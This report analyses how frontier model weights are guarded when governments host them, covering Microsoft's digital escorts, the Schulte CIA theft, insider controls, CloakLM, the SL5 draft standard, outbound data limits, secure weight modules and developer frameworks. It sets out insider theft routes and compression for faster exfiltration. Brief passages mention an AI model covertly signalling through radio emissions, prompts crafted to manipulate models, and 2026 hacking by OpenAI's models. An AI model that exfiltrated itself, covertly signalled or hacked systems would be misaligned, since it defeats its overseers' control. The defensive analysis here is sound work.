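Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the escorts and that the government approved them. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. The plan describes escorts about two-thirds of the way through. It explains that a screened operator accompanies "non-screened personnel", but does not mention that these people could be foreigners working in China, or that the escorts could be contractors. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

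Kratos, an outside assessor, was supposed to provide a further check. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, as the federal process requires, and demonstrated the escort system to it but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos vehemently denied this and said that an independent body audits its impartiality. It did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

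Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had tried to warn the government in 2024 by complaining to a Pentagon hotline and several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case that August and passed the information to DISA's management. A year later, a DISA spokesperson had trouble finding anyone at the agency who had heard of digital escorts.

An AI developer whose model runs on such a cloud inherits the host's security controls. It would probably learn about them from the same kind of document, and it has less power than DISA to demand answers. The developer should ask the host who decides which commands to run, because asking who has "access" can produce a technically correct answer that leaves this out. Microsoft could say that its foreign engineers had no direct access because an American always entered the commands for them.

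### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Pentagon clouds within days of the first article. According to ProPublica, Hegseth said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems.

In August, after a review that MeriTalk said took two weeks, Hegseth announced the Pentagon's initial findings. He said the programme had been an attempt to comply with contracting rules but had exposed the department to "unacceptable risk". The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", which ProPublica noted is milder than the notice that can lead to losing a contract. It also ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, including by hiding anything in the code.

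In September, the Pentagon issued new rules that, according to ProPublica, allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's clouds and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Logs must identify the escort and the foreign worker and record the commands they ran. The rules are much more permissive than Hegseth's statement in July, since a foreign engineer from a friendly country can still do the work with a qualified escort.

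In December, Congress put the ban on people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into law and extended it to "direct or indirect access". Indirect access includes an engineer telling somebody else what to type. The law also required the Pentagon to brief Congress by June 2026 and then every year for three years. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that December about the status of the investigation and the audit, and neither appears to have produced a public result since.

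### Who could reach the weights in a customer's facility

Escorts are one of several groups with privileged access to a machine that runs a model. The table shows what each group could access in an ordinary facility and what obstacles to stealing a usable copy of the model would remain.

| Role | What the person could reach | What a thief in this role would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator of the model server | Readable weights, unless confidential computing hides them | A way to get the file out |
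| Storage administrator | The stored weights file | The key, for an encrypted file |
| Backup administrator | Spare copies, perhaps including retired models | The key, for an encrypted backup |
| Key administrator | Decryption keys but no weights | A copy of the encrypted file |
| Hardware technician | Drives from failed servers, and data moving between chips | The key for the drives, or special equipment to read the data in transit |
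| Outside support contractor | Whatever the host's staff open or type on the contractor's behalf | An escort who doesn't notice |
| Data transfer agent, who moves files between networks | Any file that a colleague hands over | A readable copy |

The system administrator is the most dangerous of these administrators, because disk encryption doesn't protect weights in a running server's memory. Storage and backup administrators see much less if someone else holds the encryption keys.

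This assumes that different people do these jobs. A cloud company with thousands of staff can arrange that, but a ministry with one rack of machines may have only two or three administrators, who cover for one another during holidays. If one of them can both restore a backup and fetch its key, that person can decrypt the backup alone, even if the two jobs are formally separate.

When a supplier and a customer split the work of running a deployment, both have insiders. For example, AWS operates the hardware for Claude in customers' own data centres, while the customer controls the building. The customer's electrician could be alone with the server, even though they may have no password for it.

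### What a security clearance can and can't do

A clearance is the government's judgment, based on a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with secrets. The investigation makes some kinds of infiltration harder and filters out some people whom a foreign service could easily bribe or blackmail. Cleared employees also know that the government has a file on them and can prosecute them under severe laws. A developer benefits from this vetting because it has little power to investigate a host's staff itself.

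A security clearance doesn't measure skill, as the escorts showed. It also doesn't reliably predict what someone will do after a dispute with their employer.

Joshua Schulte had a clearance and worked from 2012 to 2016 as a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds hacking tools. He was also, for a time, an administrator of an agency server, according to The Record. The CIA withdrew those privileges and warned him about granting himself administrator privileges it had already revoked. According to the Justice Department, Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before losing the privileges. On April 20, 2016, after colleagues had gone home, he used that session to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the centre's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log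 files. He sent the stolen files to WikiLeaks, and a court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for espionage and other crimes.

The CIA's leaders didn't learn that the tools had been taken until almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) attributed the delay to the network's lack of user activity monitoring and thorough server logs. Users also shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable media. The agency had missed warning signs about the person responsible, and its security reviews of privileged users focused on its main network, which was separate from this one.

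The network had nevertheless passed its accreditation and complied with every CIA requirement at the time. The centre had been under pressure to build tools quickly and had neglected the security of its own systems. A new AI system that a mission team wants urgently could easily pass accreditation and still be poorly secured for the same reason.

The task force added that if someone had stolen the data for a foreign state and not published it, the CIA might still not have known about the loss. Such an undetected theft is the more likely outcome for model weights, because a state or a competitor would gain nothing by announcing that it had them.

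The report also gives some evidence about whether large files are hard to steal. The CIA could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data were stolen, a range that includes a model the size of Kimi K3. But it had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have one folder of several terabytes, partly because of the folder's size and partly because it was better protected. That fits RAND's assumption that very large transfers are easier to block.

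### Controls on insiders

Under two-person approval, one administrator can't complete a sensitive action until another agrees. Microsoft's escort system also involved two people in every job, but the escort often couldn't judge what the engineer was doing. The rule works best for actions that are rare and easy to recognise, such as exporting the weights file or removing a drive. It works badly for routine maintenance, because someone who approves 40 ordinary requests a day will stop reading them carefully. A host can reduce this problem by letting administrators run only scripts that a second engineer has already read. Two people can still conspire, though a spy would have to recruit both.

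Having separate staff hold the decryption keys would have been a good defence against Schulte's method, because stolen encrypted backups are useless without the keys. This separation protects much less against the administrator of the running server, and it fails if administrators can give themselves the key holder's permissions. The people who grant permissions therefore need to be on a separate system from the people who use them.

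Short-lived access gives an administrator privileges for one job and removes them afterwards, but sessions that are already open can outlast the privileges. When the CIA withdrew Schulte's privileges, his hidden session kept working. A system that closed every session when the privileges expired would have blocked that route. Even an hour of access can be long enough to copy the weights, since a drive that writes one gigabyte a second could take a copy of K3 in about 26 minutes. Short-lived access therefore protects the weights much better if most jobs don't include permission to read the weights file.

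Logs are only useful if the people they record can't edit them. If the CIA's server had sent each entry straight to a machine that Schulte couldn't administer, deleting the local files would have achieved little and might have raised an alarm. Somebody also has to read the logs promptly. One escort told ProPublica that malicious work by an engineer would "absolutely" get caught, but didn't know whether that would happen before the damage was done. A theft of weights can't be undone, even if investigators discover it the next morning. Logs therefore mostly deter people who expect to be caught, and help the host find out which copy leaked.

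Controlling physical media is probably the most cost-effective of these measures at an air-gapped site, where a thief can't send the file over the internet. The host can disable unused ports, search people at the exit, number every drive and destroy failed drives instead of returning them to the manufacturer. None of this needs the developer's cooperation or new technology. The weak point is legitimate transfers, because somebody must carry updates in and results out. A data transfer agent with a plausible reason to carry a drive is much more dangerous than a visitor with one in a pocket. On connected networks, a cap on outgoing data can serve a similar purpose.

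A host that could adopt only some of these controls should probably start with media control and logs that administrators can't alter, then remove standing access to the weights file. Two-person approval depends heavily on the second person's competence, though it sounds the most impressive.

### Scrambling weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, a 2026 research system from Georgia Tech, addresses the narrower threat of an attacker who reads the weights from the hardware without logging in to the server. Jain and colleagues considered three such attackers. One attaches a device to the connection between the CPU and the GPU, another reads GPU memory from a neighbouring computer, and the third uses another GPU on the same internal network.

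These attackers get raw data without the index that shows which part of the model each piece belongs to. Usually they don't need it. Serving software loads a model in order and stores it in large continuous blocks, so a thief can work out the structure from the layout. CloakLM removes that help in three ways:

- It loads the model's layers in a random order.
- It scatters the weights across GPU memory in pieces of two megabytes, and can move them again later.
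- It fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The server keeps the index, so the model still gives the same answers.

In a test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, CloakLM cut the share of address ranges stored in continuous memory from 91% to 2%. Jain and colleagues could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time when CloakLM was used. Their test assumed an attacker who knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to check against. The extra traffic helped less, raising the time needed to extract 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is still short enough for an attacker with overnight access.

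Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in normal use. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading, depending on the model. A host could easily accept these delays on a server that runs for weeks.

CloakLM does not protect against the system administrator, however. It assumes that the server's operating system and software are trustworthy, and anyone who controls them can read the index or copy the file before CloakLM scrambles it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as making theft harder. In a customer's facility, CloakLM could still hinder hardware technicians and administrators of neighbouring machines. It could also complement confidential computing, which restricts who may read GPU memory but, according to Jain and colleagues, leaves its contents unencrypted.

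The test results also may not hold for frontier models. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as K3. For the attack on the processor's connection, Jain and colleagues simulated the snooping device and used a small network of the type used for images instead of a language model. They tested existing attacks, but a thief who knew about CloakLM might look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together, instead of trying one order after another.

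### Whether government facilities are safer than developers' offices

A government could reasonably object that its own sites are safer than the offices of the AI company that supplied the weights. Los Alamos has armed guards, bans phones and employs only people the government has investigated. An AI company has many researchers who need to work with its models, and it can't imprison an employee for mishandling classified information. If insiders are the main worry, moving a copy of the weights from the company to a weapons laboratory might look like an improvement.

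The best public evidence on this comes from audits of agencies that should be among the most careful. After Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, leaked a large number of NSA files in 2013, the agency began a programme to tighten such access. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the programme's steps and found that the NSA had carried out four, according to Government Executive (2017). The agency had introduced two-person access at data centres and machine rooms, and two-stage login for administrators. But it had not fully put in place technology to oversee privileged users' activity, and it had not effectively reduced the number of those users or of data transfer agents.

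This is mixed evidence for the government's case. The NSA had physical controls that many companies probably lack, but three years after one of the worst leaks in its history, it still struggled to limit and monitor its administrators. The CIA's experience was similar. Both findings are about ten years old, and the agencies may have improved a lot since.

These failures also don't show that developers do better. Government auditors investigated them, and parts of their findings eventually became public. AI companies seldom publish anything comparable about their own administrators, so the lack of such reports is very weak evidence of good security. The claim that government facilities are safer is plausible for a site like Los Alamos, unproven in general, and rather doubtful for an ordinary ministry that has just bought its first AI server.

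Even where a government's site is more secure than the developer's, delivering a model's weights there doesn't reduce the total risk of losing them, because the developer keeps its own copy. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has a 2% chance each year of losing the model from its own systems and the government site has a 1% chance. Delivering the weights raises the total to about 3%. A government's security affects how much risk a delivery adds, so it is a good reason to choose one host over another.

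## The SL5 standard and what it would demand of a customer's facility

Developers can't tell from FedRAMP or the Pentagon's Impact Levels whether a customer's site is safe enough for their weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft dated March 2026, sets requirements intended to protect model weights at SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. The draft is written for AI companies' own sites, but a customer with a copy of the same weights would face the same attackers.

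### A draft built on government controls

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In *Security*, a talk from that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. By the time of the draft, the technical side alone had 100 people. The named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they don't necessarily endorse all of the draft.

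The draft SL5 standard is at version 0.1, and no company can yet be certified as meeting it. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, new chips and vetting programmes. The task force wants companies to prepare these early enough that they could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists a roadmap and working prototypes of new security measures as planned results.

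Most of the draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls that FedRAMP also uses. An overlay keeps the existing controls and adds guidance or specifies details the catalogue leaves open. For example, NIST's control on exfiltration requires an organisation to prevent it and to test its defences, and the overlay adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's IL6 requirements. Using SP 800-53 is a sensible choice for government customers, whose security staff already know it.

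The SL5 standard assumes much stronger attackers than an ordinary cloud review does. It plans for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who have years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main case is an AI company close to fully automating its own research, which would increasingly profit more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Each organisation decides which of its models need this protection. An old model like o3 probably would not need it, but a government that asks for a developer's newest model might be asking for one that does.

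### Weight enclaves

An SL5 site has two layers. The outer one is an air-gapped network that can join several buildings through encrypted links. Inside it are weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the weights and all the machines that work with them directly, including those that answer prompts. The rules for an enclave are strict:

- It occupies a single physical facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.
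- It runs only software that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code interactively.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave per second.
- Larger transfers go on encrypted physical media.
- Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian with the highest level of vetting.

A delivery like the one to Los Alamos could fit these rules. The developer would copy the encrypted weights from its own enclave to a drive and carry the drive to an enclave at the customer's site.

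The enclave's racks also need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Spies can pick up information from the radio emissions of electronic equipment, and the task force worries that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary those emissions to send messages out.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the chips keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the server around them or physically attacks the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and because commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Current chips also have no mechanism to stop an attacker from chaining together authorised operations that are harmless separately but leak the weights in combination.

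### How long a model takes to leave

The outbound limit works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. The minimum time to copy a model over a network is its size in bits divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit per second takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Outbound limit | One-terabyte model | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
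|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 4 years |

The draft tells organisations to set a limit according to model size and the threat, and lists the exact thresholds among its open questions. A customer's site would therefore have to start from how much output its users need.

Suppose that 1,000 weapons scientists each receive 10,000 tokens of text a day, at about four bytes per token. That comes to 40 megabytes a day for the whole site. If the site capped its output at ten times that amount to allow for busy periods, a thief who used the entire allowance would still need almost seven years to copy a one-terabyte model, which would be obsolete by then.

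At the same rate of use, however, GenAI.mil's three million intended users would receive 120 gigabytes a day, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model out in just over eight days. Splitting the users among many enclaves would lower the limit at each one, but would create more copies of the model to guard. The draft acknowledges that its approach assumes a model much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and suggests reducing that output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

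A thief can also compress the weights to steal them faster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models the chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 1%, a 93-day theft succeeds about 39% of the time. If the thief could compress the model to a tenth of its size without ruining it, the theft would take about nine days and the chance of success would rise to 91%. But a thief who has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers can use only part of the connection, which slows the theft. A cautious host should base its limit on the size of a compressed copy.

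Anthropic already uses outbound limits in its ASL-3 protections, the third tier of its safety policy, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. However, these limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the facility, which is the more likely way for weights to leave an air-gapped government site.

### What a classified facility already has

The draft takes its building rules from those for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building the US government has accredited for some of its most sensitive intelligence. An agency that already has a SCIF would start well ahead of most companies in meeting the requirements for the building and staff, but not those for the machines.

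| SL5 requirement | Typical SCIF | What the agency would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed rooms, alarms and no wireless devices | Mostly meets it | Perhaps more shielding against radio emissions |
| Deeply vetted staff | Meets it, probably better than a company could | Custodians responsible for the weights |
| Two authorised people present at all times | Usually doesn't | More staff, or fewer rooms |
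| Protected cables for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area | Only for unencrypted traffic | Protection for encrypted traffic too |
| Shielded racks | Usually doesn't | New enclosures |
| Hardware limit on outbound data | Usually doesn't | A separate enclave with its own limiter |
| Screening of incoming data for attacks on the model | Only for ordinary malware | A staging area, detection tools and reviewers |
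| Chips that hide the weights from the server | Doesn't | Chips that may not exist yet |

The task force acknowledges that the government has advantages over companies. It proposes that companies vet their staff with a private version of the government's background form, but says that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need government help. It also lets a company's own chief security officer accredit the site, but asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Agencies can also use NSA-certified encryption devices, which meet a higher standard than the draft requires and which ordinary companies can't buy.

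### Where the standard conflicts with government practice

The most serious conflict is over who can use the model. Every terminal on the SL5 network must be inside a "Red Zone", a room built to the SCIF-based rules. Only people with the task force's highest vetting level can enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. An intelligence analyst working alone in an accredited office would break the two-person rule by asking the model a question. If the government's own clearances didn't count, even a general with a top-secret clearance would need an escort. An agency and a developer could probably agree on which clearances to accept, but the two-person rule would still make ordinary office use very expensive.

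Government networks also connect far more people than an SL5 network is likely to. An IL6 cloud can connect to other secret networks, which is a large part of its value. An SL5 network can't connect to any outside network, so the Pentagon would have to bring every connected office up to the standard or keep the model on a small separate network. The scientists at Livermore and Sandia who use Venado remotely would face the same choice. Their sites could join through protected links with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, but the rooms and terminals at both ends would have to meet the standard.

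Everything that comes in from outside, including prompts, also has to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it for content designed to manipulate the model. Intelligence analysts need this protection more than most users because they often work with documents written by foreign adversaries, but they may also need answers quickly. The task force concedes that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

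The draft assumes that one organisation runs the site, so it doesn't divide authority over security between a developer and a customer. An agency is unlikely to let a developer's security chief accredit its building, and the developer has little reason to accept the agency's word that the weights are safe. A joint arrangement might work, with the government accrediting the building and the developer appointing one of the two people who approve operations on the weights. The agency would then need a cleared developer employee for routine work, which it might reasonably dislike.

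### Whether customer sites could qualify

A few government sites, such as Los Alamos, could plausibly meet most of the requirements, given several years and suitable chips. An ordinary ministry with only two administrators would struggle to meet even the two-person rule, since if one were ill, the other could be barred from entering the server room. It also buys too few chips to influence their design, and the task force warns that customers have to negotiate security features years before a chip is available. For foreign governments, the draft leaves open how to compare the vetting of people who aren't US citizens.

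Developers haven't reached this standard either. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a December 4 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders and states using novel attacks were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer met that bar.

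A customer's site therefore doesn't have to reach SL5 today to be at least as secure as the developer's. But if a developer moves its own copy to an SL5 site, a customer's copy at SL3 becomes the obvious target, and much of what the developer spent on SL5 is wasted. It would then make sense to deliver only models that don't need SL5 protection, or to deliver to very few sites.

### Risk across several sites

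Model weights have the advantage that a company can keep them in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts them with research ideas, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Each delivery of weights to a customer's facility gives up some of this advantage because it puts a copy in another place.

Suppose that each site has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, and that the sites are independent, meaning that a theft at one makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one of n sites loses them is 1 − 0.99^n:

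- 1 site: 1%
- 5 sites: 4.9%
- 10 sites: 9.6%
- 20 sites: 18.2%
- 50 sites: 39.5%

The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has good data on the real figure. The chance of at least one loss is a reasonable measure because a thief needs only one copy.

Real sites also differ in quality, and the weakest can account for most of the total risk. If nine sites each have a 0.5% annual risk, their combined risk is about 4.4%. Adding a tenth site with a 5% risk raises the total to 9.2%, so that site adds more risk than the other nine combined. A developer might therefore reduce risk more by refusing to deploy to one badly run ministry than by improving nine good facilities.

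The independence assumption is probably wrong, but the error could go either way. Sites with the same servers, software and contractors share the same flaws, so thefts would tend to happen together. For a given risk per site, that clustering makes the chance of at least one theft lower than the formula gives. If ten sites always failed together, the total would stay at 1%. But a patient intelligence service can look for the easiest site, and each new site gives it another option. It can also use what it learns from a failed attempt at one site against the next. More sites probably mean more risk, but the increase may be far from proportional.

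### Secure weight modules

A developer could worry less about the security of the customer's building if the hardware protected the weights by itself. Gekker and colleagues describe a proposed device for this, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and run the model inside one sealed, tamper-resistant unit. Banks already protect encryption keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, but those do fairly simple calculations, whereas a weight module would need roughly the computing power of a full GPU.

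The module differs from confidential computing in how much it leaves out. A confidential server still depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers and would accept only a few commands. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The developer checks a signed report that the module is genuine and correctly configured, then loads the weights.
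2. The module keeps the weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory for prompts and answers.
3. Users send prompts through a narrow interface that lets them run the model but has no command for reading the weights.
4. A separate monitor checks that the chip is performing only valid operations.
5. If the module detects tampering, it erases its secrets.

Nobody has built a complete module, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to be several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against capable states would alone take 18 months to four years, because the existing US standard for such devices was not explicitly designed to stop those attackers. They suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. Their experts considered the module important but did not rank it in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which takes into account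 how difficult the work is. That ranking seems about right, since the module could be very useful but needs a new kind of chip.

Even a perfect seal would not prevent distillation, in which a customer trains another model on the model's answers. The module could return less detail, add noise or check for suspicious patterns of questions, but researchers don't yet have a theory of how much these measures protect a model. In an isolated government facility, the module would have to detect those patterns on its own, because the developer wouldn't see the questions.

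The design also has practical drawbacks for governments. An inference-only module couldn't retrain the model on secret data, which France's armed forces want Mistral to do. If the store accepts weights only once, a new model might require new hardware. Changing the module's internal software can alter its signed report, so even a routine fix could make a genuine module look fake. The developer, the chipmaker and the government would each have reasons to want to hold the keys. The largest models would probably need several linked modules, with protected connections between them.

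A simpler approach is to build the weights into the chip. Taalas makes chips that each run one model and produce about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Such a chip has no separate weights file for an administrator to copy. But a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read the weights from the silicon, and every new model needs a new chip.

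Software that ties weights to approved hardware is closer to ordinary use. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE published in September. The manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it doesn't show whether the system could withstand an owner who forges those reports.

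## How the cases divide security duties and accountability

A government that runs a model on its own machines takes over most of the work of guarding the weights, but the developer still bears most of the loss if someone steals them. Contracts could correct this mismatch, but most of them are secret. Of the published terms, only Google's for air-gapped Gemini clearly require the customer to tell the developer about a breach.

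### Seven deployments compared

In this table, "unknown" means that the parties haven't published an answer, and "probably" or "presumably" marks an inference from what they have published.

| Duty | o3 at Los Alamos | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | OpenAI on the Pentagon's classified cloud | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped | OpenAI for Germany | Mistral for the French armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
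| Holds readable weights besides the developer | Probably the laboratory | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody, by design | Unknown | Unknown; Delos probably has a copy | Probably the ministry |
| Holds the decryption keys | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Presumably Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Runs the hardware | Laboratory | Cloud companies | Probably Amazon | Customer | Google or a partner | Delos and Arvato | Presumably the ministry |
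| Vets the staff | US government | US government | US government | Presumably the customer | Unknown | Presumably German authorities | Presumably the ministry |
| Approves updates | Presumably the laboratory | Pentagon | Unknown | Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sees prompts | Laboratory | Presumably the government side | Pentagon; perhaps cleared OpenAI staff | Customer | Presumably the customer | Unknown | Presumably the ministry |
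| Can stop the model | Laboratory | Pentagon or its hosts | Pentagon or host; OpenAI through the host | Customer or Google | Whoever operates it on site | Delos or Arvato | Presumably the ministry |
| Must tell the developer about a theft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Customer | Unknown | Unknown |

Where an entry is unknown, someone may still have the duty. OpenAI and Anthropic have capable lawyers who would surely have asked for a term requiring notice of a theft, and they may well have got it. But outsiders can't check, including smaller developers that want to know what is normal when negotiating their own deals.

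For Claude, the table has more about control than about theft, because Anthropic's lawsuit was mostly about control.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a standard arrangement called the shared responsibility model. In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the physical machines and the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which means looking after its own data, deciding who may log in and configuring whatever it installs. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the operating system itself, whereas one that rents a finished application mostly manages accounts and data.

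This works fairly well because each party secures what it controls, and customers have good reasons to protect their own data. It also works for a developer that rents servers for its own online service, since the developer is then the cloud provider's customer and the weights are its data.

The usual division of security work between host and customer fits poorly when model weights sit on a government's machines, because it assigns no role to an outside owner. The developer owns the weights but may not be able to log in to the machines, and the customer or host controls everything around the weights. When the government also runs the hardware, it takes on both the host's and the customer's shares of the security work for an asset it doesn't own.

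A ministry also has a weak incentive to protect the weights, because its model still works after a thief copies them. Leaked prompts would do the ministry far more harm.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and the ministry $1 million. Better controls would cost $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of a theft from 2% to 1%. They would save the developer an expected $5 million a year and the ministry $10,000. The controls are worth the money, but the ministry would have to install them and has almost no financial reason to do so.

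The developer could pay for the controls itself, or offer a discount to customers that have them. The government would also have its own reason to guard the weights if it retrained the model on secret files. Those protections would cover most of what the developer cares about, as long as nobody leaves the original weights on a less protected machine.

### What developers' safety frameworks promise

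Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will manage severe risks from its models, including theft. None of the current versions has a clause on copies that customers hold.

The closest provision in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the Responsible Scaling Officer review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy. A deal to put Claude on a classified network would presumably qualify. The officer could refuse a bad contract, but the policy doesn't list the terms a contract must contain.

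Anthropic also promises regular Risk Reports on all its publicly deployed models and on some models it uses internally. Claude Gov is arguably neither, since it goes only to national security agencies. Anthropic can choose to cover such a model in the reports, and it can redact details to comply with national security restrictions or contracts.

The policy also keeps Anthropic's existing security standard, ASL-3, as a minimum. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from that standard. One reason it gave was that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't change the overall risk much. A host's administrators add to the number of people who could steal one. The increase may be too small to undermine the argument about misuse, but a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit only one administrator.

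OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people among its protections for "unreleased model weights", but OpenAI doesn't explain whether these apply at a customer's site. The framework also lists several ways OpenAI might learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, user complaints, and notification by regulators or the press, but doesn't mention notice from a customer hosting the model. In a separate post, OpenAI promised to give recommended security controls to outside partners that run its riskier tests. It could do the same for government hosts, and perhaps already does privately.

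Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels. Google recommends a level it calls SL2+ for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up AI research. SL2+ adds measures against insiders, such as background checks on people with sensitive access. On hardware that a ministry owns, Google would have to rely partly on the ministry for those checks.

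Google also considers small, private deployments potentially much less risky than public ones, and may skip a full assessment of dangerous capabilities for some of them. That makes sense for misuse but not for theft, because a thief needs only one copy from a poorly guarded building.

These gaps are part of a wider vagueness in developers' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. They scored earlier versions of the frameworks. A low score doesn't prove that a company behaves badly, but vague commitments make it hard to tell when a developer has broken them.

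### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill in nearly its final form, is the best summary of the law's terms.

The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against transfer by insiders or outsiders. The phrase could mean any weights the developer hasn't published, which would include a closed model at Los Alamos. It could also mean the weights of models that nobody outside the company uses yet, in which case the duty would end when copies started to spread. The first reading fits the purpose of the law better.

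The reporting duty is narrower. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a spy stole a complete frontier model without causing such harm, nobody would have to tell California. Lawmakers had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, to meet opponents' concerns. The developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The host has no duty to report because the law applies to whoever trained the model.

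The law has no general exemption for models that developers sell to national security agencies, but several provisions have a similar effect. Lawful federal government activity doesn't count as a "catastrophic risk", and developers may redact their published documents to protect national security, though they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law also protects some employees of developers who report dangers, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection. An administrator at a government laboratory who noticed a theft would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

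*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that the law also didn't cover the 2026 hacking by OpenAI's models. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The new rules could require developers to report a theft before anyone gets hurt. California would find it much harder to impose the same duty on a federal laboratory, because states generally can't regulate federal operations directly.

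### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers customers' copies better. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, they commit to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The detailed measures include a registry of every device and location that stores the weights. They apply to "unreleased" weights, which leaves the same doubt as in California, but a closed model on a ministry's server probably belongs in the registry.

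Under the code, a developer also has five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as somebody copying its weights, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The security commitments don't apply to models weaker than the best openly published ones, so they probably no longer cover an old model like o3.
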